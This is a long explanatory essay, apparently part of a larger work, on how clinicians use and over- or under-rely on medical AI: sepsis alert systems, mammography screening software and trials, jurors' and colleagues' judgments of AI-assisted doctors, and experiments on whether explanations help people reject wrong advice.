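At Emory, 3.5% of patients had sepsis. The software flagged 60% of them and about 6% of patients without it, so roughly a quarter of its alerts were correct. For half to be correct, it would have to flag only about 2.2% of patients without sepsis while still catching 60% of cases. Patriot had the same problem with rare targets in Iraq, where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles.

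Staff therefore find no sepsis in most of the patients they check. If 12% of alerts are right, as with the first Epic model, a nurse who answers five has a 53% chance of finding no sepsis. If each check took ten minutes, staff would spend about 30 hours on the alerts from 1,000 stays. That is more than six hours for each patient with sepsis who would otherwise have got antibiotics late.

This arithmetic counts each patient only once, but the software recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. Healthcare Innovation reports that staff who reassessed patients every time the first model's score exceeded 6 would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alerts for every true one when they judged each patient's stay as a whole, but 24 false alerts for every true one when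 they judged each prediction separately. The second figure is closer to what a nurse would experience.

Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend that hospitals mute repeat alerts for some hours, but warn that this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. Muting can even make them less useful. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later warnings as sepsis approached.

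Staff may also ignore correct alerts that tell them nothing new. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist there, suspects the first Epic model partly picked up doctors' own suspicions, since patients usually get blood cultures and antibiotics only after a doctor begins to worry. Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which that model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only scores from before treatment.

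The second version seems to have less of this problem. Its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 at the four health systems when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, a common blood test for suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also concluded that it had no significant loss at Mass General Brigham. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so some of its accuracy there may still come from doctors' suspicions.

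Ignoring most alerts is therefore not always algorithm aversion. A nurse who expects the next alert to be false is usually right, and her trust may be well calibrated overall, but she cannot tell from the alerts which ones are true. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff typically respond to only 6–45% of alerts from decision support unless a hospital assigns people to the task. At those rates, staff who picked alerts at random would follow up between one and ten of the first Epic model's 22 true alerts per 1,000 stays.

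### TREWS and the clinicians who used it

Users of TREWS responded far more often. Henry and colleagues cite a two-year evaluation at five hospitals, in which the system issued 31,591 alerts across 469,419 patient visits and stays. Doctors and other clinicians authorized to assess patients entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours. The system caught 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

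These figures amount to 67 TREWS alerts per 1,000 patients, compared with 181 for the first Epic model at Michigan. Clinicians evaluated about 60 of the 67 and confirmed about 23. The two systems' accuracy is not directly comparable, because clinicians judged the TREWS alerts just after seeing them, whereas the Michigan researchers applied fixed criteria afterwards. Evaluating an alert could mean quickly dismissing it, so the 89% measures how often clinicians responded to alerts, not how often they followed them.

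In a 2022 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Roy Adams, Katharine Henry and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis at the five hospitals. TREWS had flagged all of them before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than those whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, their death rate was lower by 3.3 percentage points, or about 19% in relative terms.

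The main weakness of this study is that every patient was in a hospital with TREWS, so it compares fast with slow responses to the system rather than hospitals with and without it. Clinicians who confirm alerts quickly may work on better-staffed wards or be more attentive, and sepsis may be easier to confirm and treat in patients with obvious symptoms. Adjusting for the severity of illness does not remove these differences. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality, but the researchers did not assign patients to fast or slow responses.

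Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses at one of these hospitals, a 285-bed community hospital, to find out why they used TREWS. None of them fully understood how it worked. Some thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had, but TREWS had learned patterns of risk from past patients.

The clinicians did not think that knowing the reasons for a particular alert would change their decisions. The screen offered some explanation by listing the measurements behind each alert and starring the most important ones, but clinicians had little time to look at such features. The interviews therefore show that these users could do without explanations, though better ones might still have been useful.

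The clinicians gave other reasons for trusting the system. They had seen how it behaved with different patients, and colleagues or heads of department had recommended it. Some had also read about its validation. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study were like "the patients that I'm treating", which is what local validation should establish. Hospital staff could ask the developers questions, and the developers changed the system in response.

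One of those changes made the alerts easier to check. TREWS sent an alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ damage, so a doctor who went to the bedside could usually find something to confirm or contradict the warning. This gave up some early warning, but Henry and colleagues think that clinicians would have rejected earlier alerts that they had no way to verify.

TREWS also had the advantage of following an unpopular alert that repeatedly interrupted doctors about patients they had already assessed. One doctor called the earlier alert "irritating". Every clinician interviewed preferred TREWS, but their answers do not show how much of that preference came from its accuracy and how much from the end of those interruptions.

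Another limitation of the interviews is that several of the researchers had helped develop TREWS. The sample may also have left out clinicians who disliked the system, because it included only those who answered an invitation and had used TREWS for at least six months. Doctors said that an alert could make them consider another diagnosis but did not sway them. However, people do not always know what influences them. Several interviewees worried that colleagues would stop assessing patients for themselves, and one said they had seen it happen.

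### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who made the calls

At Duke's hospital, too, earlier software for detecting patients who were getting worse had produced alarm fatigue without improving their outcomes. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team of clinicians and data scientists spent more than two years designing a replacement.

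Sepsis Watch used a deep neural network trained on the hospital's own records, which made it more opaque than the first Epic model, a conventional statistical formula. The clinical leaders accepted this because they cared more about how many alerts were right than about explanations. They reasoned that doctors treat sepsis in much the same way whatever its cause, so explaining an alert would rarely change the treatment. Like the first Epic model, Sepsis Watch took account of whether doctors had already ordered lactate tests or antibiotics, so some of its warnings may also have reflected doctors' own suspicions of sepsis.

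Before the launch in November 2018, the team ran the system silently for three months on live patient data. They corrected errors in how the software read the hospital's records and tested each step from the incoming data to the screen. They set the threshold based on how many alerts a nurse could handle, and agreed on a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinical leaders then reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, when the outcome was often clearer. They had instructions to contact the ward if they saw a patient who needed immediate attention.

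This trial tested more of the system than an accuracy measure would have. A model with an excellent AUC could still fail because a laboratory had renamed a test or one nurse received 20 alerts at once. But the review of 50 cases covered only patients the software had flagged, so it could reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

Duke sent the alerts to a tablet held by a nurse from the rapid response team, rather than to the emergency doctors, who were already tired of alerts. The team has critical-care experience and attends deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. The nurse reviewed the list of patients and telephoned the emergency doctor about every one who met the criteria for sepsis or was at high risk, which on an average day was about 21 patients out of some 200 visits. The doctor had to examine the case and agree before the nurse could move a patient to the treatment list.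 The nurse then tracked whether the patient received the tests and antibiotics on time.

A phone call from a colleague is harder to ignore than a message on a screen, but making it is awkward for the nurse. She is interrupting a doctor in another department about a patient she may not have seen, on the advice of software whose reasoning neither of them can inspect. Like a first officer correcting a captain, she learns from the response whether it is safe to speak up next time. These nurses had had little contact with the emergency doctors, so they had little existing trust to rely on.

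Before the launch, the team therefore spent nearly a dozen hours a week for four weeks building relationships between the two groups, and leaders of both met every week. Doctors and nurses who had helped design Sepsis Watch recommended it to their colleagues, while the statisticians mostly stayed in the background. On the first day, the medical director of the emergency department told the doctors to expect calls starting at noon. This gave the nurses more authority than their rank alone would have.

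The team also took care not to challenge the doctors' authority. They described Sepsis Watch as a tool and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in presentations. Sendak and colleagues report that hospital managers wanted performance statistics, but doctors and nurses were more interested in individual patients, so the team began preparing reports on what had happened to each one. These reports could give staff some of the feedback that is hard to get when treating sepsis.

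Even with this preparation, the team had to change how staff relayed warnings. At first, when a patient was waiting for treatment that a doctor had already ordered, the rapid response nurse called the charge nurse, who managed incoming patients and was supposed to pass the message on. The team soon had the rapid response nurse call the patient's own nurse directly.

Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the project for the research institute Data & Society. Their 2020 report, *Repairing Innovation*, describes the nurses' efforts to fit the software into the hospital as "repair work", which included judging when and how to approach a busy doctor. This supports the view that a nurse's standing with doctors affected whether doctors acted on her warnings. But the evidence comes from interviews and observation, without a comparison of how often doctors acted on calls from nurses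 they knew well and nurses they did not.

Sendak and colleagues did not report whether patients did better. Before the launch, 51% of patients with sepsis in the emergency department received antibiotics and the two recommended tests within three hours, and the team planned to compare this figure with later results. Nguyen and colleagues say the approach was associated with faster antibiotic treatment but give no figures. Even with figures, comparing results before and after the launch would not separate the effect of the software from the effects of the nurses and two years of attention to sepsis.

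The model itself may work elsewhere. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports a test on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system, and *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* describes the model's performance across health systems as strong. Such a test shows that the scores are accurate for other patients, but not whether nurses there could persuade doctors to act on them.

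### What testing, design, staffing and relationships contributed

The evidence is clearest on local testing. The Michigan study showed that hospitals had been relying on a model that missed two thirds of cases, and later studies showed that the right threshold differs greatly between hospitals. Testing can also show in advance how many alerts staff will receive, as it did at Duke. The direct effect of testing on trust is less certain. Some TREWS users mentioned validation as a reason for trusting the system, but no study has compared staff who had seen local test results with staff who had not.

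It is also unclear how much local adjustment improves accuracy. The adjusted copy of Epic's second version had an AUC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, and the standard copy had 0.86 at Tufts, but the patients and methods differed, so the gap may be unrelated to the adjustment. The other four health systems adjusted the model before using it, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it would have performed unadjusted.

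The design of the alerts probably matters too. TREWS let clinicians confirm, dismiss or pause an alert, and it alerted them only when there were signs they could check. But the hospital introduced these features together with a more accurate model and a team of developers who answered questions, so the high response rate could be due to any of them. Mirugwe thinks a major reason TREWS did better than the Epic model was that clinicians helped design it, but acknowledges that the two also differed in their data, definitions of sepsis and the support they received.

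At Duke, the effects of staffing and relationships are even harder to separate, because the hospital assigned nurses to make the calls and built up their contacts with the doctors as parts of the same plan. If another hospital gave its nurses the tablet without the weeks of preparation, doctors might ignore the calls. Or the calls might work just as well, because the nurses making them have critical-care experience. A hospital group could test this by introducing the nurses in all its emergency departments and the preparation in a randomly chosen half.

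The effect of accuracy would be easier to isolate, because the four health systems in the 2026 study changed nothing else about how staff received and handled alerts when they replaced the first Epic model with the second. If staff began to respond more often after the switch, better accuracy would be the most likely reason. The study measured how well the alerts predicted sepsis, but not how often staff acted on them.

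## Mammogram readers: wrong suggestions, seniority and blame

The readers in breast screening are mostly radiologists, who look for cancer on mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Researchers can usually establish whether a reading was right, because biopsies confirm the cancers that readers find, and many of those they miss cause symptoms within a few years. In most European programmes, two readers examine every mammogram (double reading), and difficult cases go to a joint discussion. Fewer than one in 100 screened women has cancer, so readers spend most of their time on normal images, and many countries have too few readers. Software that marks suspicious areas or sorts mammograms by risk could take over part of this work, provided that readers notice when it is wrong.

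### Twelve wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how likely a finding is to be cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
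|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), yet they rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so seniority made a difference mainly when it was wrong.

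At these rates, an inexperienced reader would rate about 25 of the last 40 mammograms correctly, and a very experienced reader between 28 and 29. The supposed AI was right on 28, so even the very experienced readers hardly improved on it, and the inexperienced readers would have done better to copy it every time.

Seniority helped most when the software rated a mammogram as more serious than it was. On the researchers' measure of how far such suggestions raised readers' own ratings, inexperienced readers scored 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. A likely reason is that senior radiologists have seen more harmless lumps and calcium deposits that look alarming at first, so they are better able to recognise one when the software overrates it.

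### Why practice may differ

Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so these figures do not show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60% correctly on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points and right ones raised it by 20. The two columns also come from different images, which may have differed in difficulty. And because BI-RADS has several categories, some readers who gave a wrong rating may have chosen a different one from the wrong category suggested.

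The researchers simulated the AI suggestions and chose which ones would be wrong. A real system tends to make mistakes on particular kinds of image, which readers can learn to recognise, or on images that people also find hard. The experiment therefore could not show whether radiologists would have spotted a real system's errors more or less easily.

An error rate of 12 in 40 is also much higher than a hospital would knowingly accept. Over thousands of mammograms, readers would probably notice that nearly a third of the ratings were wrong and start to rely on them less. As in the cockpit, readers would have less reason to check a system that seldom fails. Even if they followed a larger share of its errors, the total harm could be smaller because there would be fewer errors.

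The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made trust reasonable. A system that was wrong 30% of the time would get ten in a row right only about 3% of the time, so the readers had fair evidence that this one was more accurate. Then its performance changed without warning. This is closer to a software update or a new X-ray machine suddenly making a hospital's reliable system worse than to ordinary use of a stable one. The radiologists also had no second reader, and no patient could be harmed.

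### When the software marks nothing

In July 2026, Adnan Taib, Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham published a smaller study of a commercial AI system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers examined 60 mammograms without the software and again six weeks later with it, while cameras tracked their eyes.

The set included 14 cancers that the software failed to mark. The median reader detected 71% of these (about ten) when working alone, but only 39% (five or six) with the software. The readers made omission errors on cancers they could often find without help.

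Readers did better with the software even on 14 normal mammograms that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% on their own. The software gave each mark a score, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area they already found suspicious. On one normal mammogram, six of ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so when they saw that the software's highest score for any area was 35 out of 100.

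The readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second when the software had missed a cancer (0.44 compared with 0.47). That drop seems too small to explain the whole fall in detection. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it, but eye-tracking alone cannot confirm this.

Every reader did the unaided round first, so the study can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of seeing the images a second time. Practice should have helped them find more cancers, though, not fewer. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, lists other limitations, including the use of a single vendor's software and readers with much experience of mammograms but little of AI. Two thirds of the mammograms in the set also showed cancer, a far higher proportion than any screening unit sees.

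Together, the two experiments suggest that experience protects readers better when the AI raises a false alarm than when it fails to flag a cancer. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers may overlook a change in an AI system's performance after an update. She recommends that each institution regularly validate its system on a separate set of mammograms representative of its own patients.

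### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women attending routine screening in southwest Sweden to AI-supported reading or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

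The software, Transpara, gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The table's figures come from *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) and cover the first 80,000 women in the trial, half of them in the AI group.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas | Cancers found |
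|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 (one in about 5,000) |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 (one in 212) |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 (one in 14) |

Radiologists saw the score before they started but were told to keep the marks hidden until they had read the image themselves. They then turned the marks on and either made a decision or referred the case to a meeting of two radiologists. The second reader of a high-risk mammogram could see the first reader's decision, as is normal in that region.

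The researchers showed the scores early in the hope that readers would be more hesitant to recall women with low scores, reducing false alarms, and would search harder when the score was high. They wanted readers to calibrate their trust case by case. This could work because, as the table shows, a score of 10 meant a far higher risk than a score of 5.

But if the software gives a cancer a low score, one reader examines the mammogram instead of two, and that reader starts with a reason to expect no cancer and gets no marks from the software. One software error therefore weakens two safeguards, much as a shared belief about the autothrottle weakened the checks of all three Asiana pilots. Only counting the cancers that appear later, as the trial did, can show whether this harm outweighs the software's benefit.

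Several precautions limited the risk. Earlier studies had tested the same version of the software on past mammograms, where 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and 14 of the 16 had more than five. The team monitored recall rates throughout and could have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to three cancers per 1,000 women. The software's makers had calibrated it to give about 10% of women a score of 10, but only 7.2% received one in the trial, more than a quarter fewer than a unit would have expected if it had planned its staffing from the makers' figure.

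### Cancers found and cancers missed

Hernström and colleagues report the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal result and either before the next screening or within two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
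|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with the software than without it, while doing 44% fewer readings and raising almost the same number of false alarms. This is much stronger evidence than a laboratory test, because the women screened were randomly assigned to readings with or without the software and the radiologists were doing their usual work.

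The result for interval cancers is less certain. They were 12% less frequent in the group screened with the software, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20% in exchange for the saved work, so the trial met its target. It did not show that the software reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases".

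Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93). If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, the fall would have been much larger. Some of the gap may be chance, but the other extra cancers are probably ones that the next screening would have caught, or slow ones that might never have harmed the woman. Early detection may help a woman with the first kind but exposes a woman with the second to needless treatment. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, and the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase, which is reassuring. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that none of the three MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths.

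The radiologists had instructions to recall every woman the software placed in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they used their own judgment and recalled only 38.9% of this group. Among the first 80,000 women, they recalled 189 from the group, and 136 of those (72%) had cancer. Recalling all 490 women in the group would have found at least 136 cancers and caused up to 354 false alarms.

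MASAI tested the sorting, the scores and the marks as one package, so it cannot show which of them led to the extra cancers being found. It also used one make of X-ray machine, one version of one program and mostly experienced staff. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, and her colleagues expect that the experience required to read mammograms alone will need revision, and they warn that good results could lead to over-reliance. Lång told AuntMinnie that the effect on the radiologists' own skill is still being studied.

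### Other ways to share the reading

Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use such software, and quotes Lång calling it "a rather low bar to get started". It is harder to know how well the software will work in a new place. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) combined 14 studies of software working alone and found an average AUC of 0.89, but their estimate for a new programme ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. They conclude that each programme needs local validation before deployment.

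Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a different division of work, in which software replaces the second reader and people settle the disagreements. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, and pairs of readers decided every case that needed arbitration. The results were about as accurate as those of two human readers, and the number of first and second readings halved. But arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and 142% at the other, where staff arbitrate only disagreements.

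The pairs also rejected the software's correct recall recommendations for 93 cancers. Doctors had found 13 of these cancers at the original screening, 28 between screenings and 52 at the next round three years later. Judged by outcome, this is algorithm aversion, the opposite of what happened in the experiments by Dratsch and Taib.

It is less clear that the readers judged badly. In 84 of the 93 cases, specialists had recorded where the cancer was, and in 36 of these the software had marked the wrong place. A reader who looked there and found nothing had good reason to overrule it, even though the woman had cancer. In another 24 cases, the software had marked the cancer correctly and nothing else. Arbitration also spared roughly 3,900 women without cancer a recall, so accepting more of the software's advice would have meant recalling more such women. Warren and colleagues think better explanations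 could help readers recognise the early cancers, but they did not test any.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, which describes the British GEMINI study, found that its main workflow detected 10.4% more cancers than double reading without recalling more women, and could reduce workload by up to 31%. A much larger, randomised British trial, EDITH, began recruiting in November 2026. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years. The researchers tested four AI systems for accuracy beforehand, and staff will still make all clinical decisions.

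### Own judgement first, or the software first

Readers can see the software's output before they look at the image, after they have formed a view, or only when colleagues discuss the case. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the output while reading. Two of them read each mammogram, and the software acted as a third reader whose high scores sent a case to discussion even if both had cleared it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). In MASAI, readers saw the score at once but the marks only at the end.

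Reading the mammogram before seeing the software's marks plausibly helps when the software misses something, because the reader has searched the whole image before the absence of a mark can reassure her. She has also formed her own opinion, so she notices any disagreement with the software and has to resolve it. If she sees the marks first, she may never find out that she would have disagreed.

An experiment with chest X-rays suggests that many doctors who give their own answer first will still take good advice rather than cling to that answer. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 emergency doctors in Turkey to look for a collapsed lung on 20 images, then showed them the software's result. In the subtle cases, doctors first answered 339 times that there was no collapse. After seeing the software's alert, they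 ordered a CT scan in 211 of those 339 instances (62%). Doctors at every level of seniority ordered more scans after seeing the output.

However, every output in that experiment was correct, so a doctor who always deferred to the software would have appeared to have excellent judgment. The experiment also had no group that saw the software's output first. Experiments outside medicine have had mixed results on whether deciding first reduces over-reliance, and neither MASAI nor ScreenTrustCAD compared the two orders. The case for radiologists reading the mammogram first therefore rests more on reasoning than on measured errors.

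### How jurors judge the two orders

The evidence on blame is more direct. In a 2026 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the software had flagged. About 75% faulted the radiologist when the scan had been read only once, after the radiologist saw the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag.

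The patient's harm and the software's warning were the same in both versions, and only the evidence of independent effort differed. If the two groups were about equal in size, the true difference probably lies between 11 and 33 percentage points. But the participants were members of the public responding to a short description, without lawyers, expert witnesses or discussion with other jurors, so the percentages are not a forecast of real verdicts.

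An earlier experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in 2025, also tested whether knowing the software's error rate affected which side jurors took. When software had found a brain bleed that the radiologist missed, 73% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 56% when there was no software. Telling jurors how often the software's alarms were false reduced that share from 73% to 49%. If a hospital has validation figures, they can therefore protect a radiologist who had good reason to reject an alarm.

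These findings give radiologists a legal reason to read scans twice, whether or not the second reading catches more bleeds. That reading could take up much of the time the software saves. The findings also give radiologists a reason to accept doubtful alarms, since rejecting one that proves right looks worse than having had no software. Patients could have more unnecessary tests as a result. Thomas Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias, but fear of blame for contradicting the software could increase it.

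### How colleagues judge clinicians who use AI

Clinicians who use AI also risk their standing with colleagues. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (2025), Haiyang Yang, Tinglong Dai and colleagues gave each of 276 practising clinicians one of three descriptions of a doctor. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated her clinical skill at an average of 5.93 when she used no AI, 4.99 when she used it to check her own decision and 3.79 when she used it as her main decision-making tool. The same clinicians thought, on balance, that such tools help to ensure accuracy.

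This penalty predates generative AI. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007), 131 senior medical students rated a doctor who used no computer aid, followed one or overruled one. They rated the doctor who used no aid as the best diagnostician, ahead of even the doctor who overruled the aid.

Both experiments used written descriptions of strangers. In a real department, colleagues have years of evidence about each other's skill, so a doctor's use of software may hardly change their opinion. The effect is likely to be strongest for newcomers, because their colleagues have little other evidence. Perceived skill is also only one reason to trust a doctor, and neither experiment measured whether participants would have depended on the doctor's judgement.

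Still, the penalty gives a junior radiologist a reason to hide that she used the software, and juniors seem to be the readers the software misleads most. If she follows a wrong suggestion without saying so, and a senior colleague who has seen the same suggestion agrees with her, he may think they reached independent opinions when both came from the software. If he knew she had used it, he could ask what she thought before she saw its output.

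Readers have much less reason to hide their use of the software if their department decides for everyone when to use it. In the MASAI trial in Malmö, the procedure determined which mammograms came with a risk score, so using the software revealed nothing about a reader's confidence or skill. Recording each reader's first impression before the software's marks appear would go further, because colleagues could see who had changed their mind and in which direction. Over time, they could learn whose disagreements with the software deserve attention.

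## Experiments on explanations: when they help people reject wrong advice

A radiologist who doubts a colleague's reading can ask for the reasons and judge whether they are sound. Software explanations are supposed to allow a similar check. In the hypothetical case of the man who fell, suppose the software marks his head scan as clear and adds a heat map of the areas that most influenced this result. The map can help the junior doctor catch a missed bleed only if it reflects what actually drove the result, she has the time and knowledge to check it, and she takes the trouble to do so. What she finds must also differ between right and wrong results, so a map that looks equally sensible in both cases would not help her.

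If any of these conditions fails, the explanation may still make the software look competent. She might then accept more of its advice, including the wrong advice.

### A small average gain

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI). Across 7,706 participants, people who received advice with explanations made slightly more accurate decisions than people who received advice alone, by 0.09 standard deviations. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, so an effect of this size would mean about one more correct decision in 100. The advantage of explained advice over no advice was much larger (0.52 standard deviations), so most of the benefit probably comes from the advice itself.

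Even this small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, such as those that excluded participants after assigning them to groups. In studies at low risk it was 0.05, which Haag could not distinguish from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Highlighting features produced a gain of 0.11 and showing similar cases a gain of 0.07, while counterfactuals produced a loss of 0.02.

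These averages combine right and wrong advice, so accuracy may have risen only because people accepted more of both when most of the advice was right. Only experiments that report results separately for right and wrong advice can show whether explanations help people reject wrong advice.

### More acceptance, but no better discrimination

Mishra and colleagues reported separately how often people followed right advice and how often they rejected wrong advice. Half of their 240 participants saw a language model's price judgements with short explanations written by the model. These participants followed right advice 74.6% of the time, compared with 69.9% for those without explanations. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0%. The difference in rejecting wrong advice could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with explanations lowering the rate to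 about 32%, raising it to about 44%, or anything in between.

The advice was correct 75% of the time, so these rates imply that explanations raised accuracy from about 62% to 65%. The whole gain came from participants accepting more of the correct advice. They would have scored 75% by always following the advice.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) had already pointed out this weakness in the evidence for explanations. In the earlier experiments it reviewed, explanations brought people's accuracy closer to the system's, but the system alone was still more accurate. A person who copied all of the system's answers would therefore have appeared to use the explanations very well.

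The researchers chose tasks on which people and the system were about equally accurate. Groups of about 100 people judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the system's advice and its confidence in that advice, while others also saw an explanation.

None of the explanations did significantly better than confidence alone in any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, participants were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure and 88% when the software also highlighted the most influential words. When the system was wrong, explaining its recommended answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions. It made them slightly more accurate on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the system's mistakes there without help.

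Few participants seem to have used the explanations for checking. In a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had worked, 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% mentioned using them to check the system's reasoning. Some participants used the highlighted words to read faster. The 5% figure is probably an underestimate, because people may have checked without mentioning it.

A 2026 experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, suggests why explanations can help and harm at once. The 200 participants classified prices using AI advice that came with or without explanations. Those who found the system more transparent were less likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice. But they also tended to think the system more competent and to hold it more responsible for the decision, and both beliefs were associated with more of these mistakes.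 The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not the beliefs, so something else may explain the link between the beliefs and the mistakes.

### When checking is easier than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) attribute many of the disappointing results to the time and effort it takes to check advice. For instance, to judge an argument about a reading passage, people have to read the passage. By then they have done most of the work of answering the question, so they would have little reason to bother with the explanation.

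The researchers tested this idea with mazes. Participants chose which of four exits a maze led to, with advice that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the path to the suggested exit drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

On small and medium mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong advice. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the drawn path accepted wrong advice less often. Participants who instead received the path as a list of words, such as "left, up, right", accepted wrong advice about as often as people with no explanation, presumably because following the list through the maze was tedious.

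In another version, the path changed colour after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, though each faced only about three. Participants also accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

The maze experiments show that explanations can help people reject wrong advice if the explanation makes the error visible. But the researchers guaranteed this by drawing every wrong path through a wall. A heat map on a head scan doesn't show so clearly that the advice is wrong. If it marks an irrelevant area, the doctor learns that something is odd, but she still has to read the whole scan to find out whether there is a bleed.

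Checking an explanation can even mislead people. In the London mammogram study, the software sometimes correctly recommended a recall but marked the wrong place on the image, which gave readers a reason to reject the recommendation.

### Heat maps in front of clinicians

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heat maps could warn clinicians about a biased system. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure. Some of the advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The table shows how each kind of advice changed the clinicians' accuracy, which was 73% without advice.

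| Advice | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 |
| Normal model with heat map | +4.4 |
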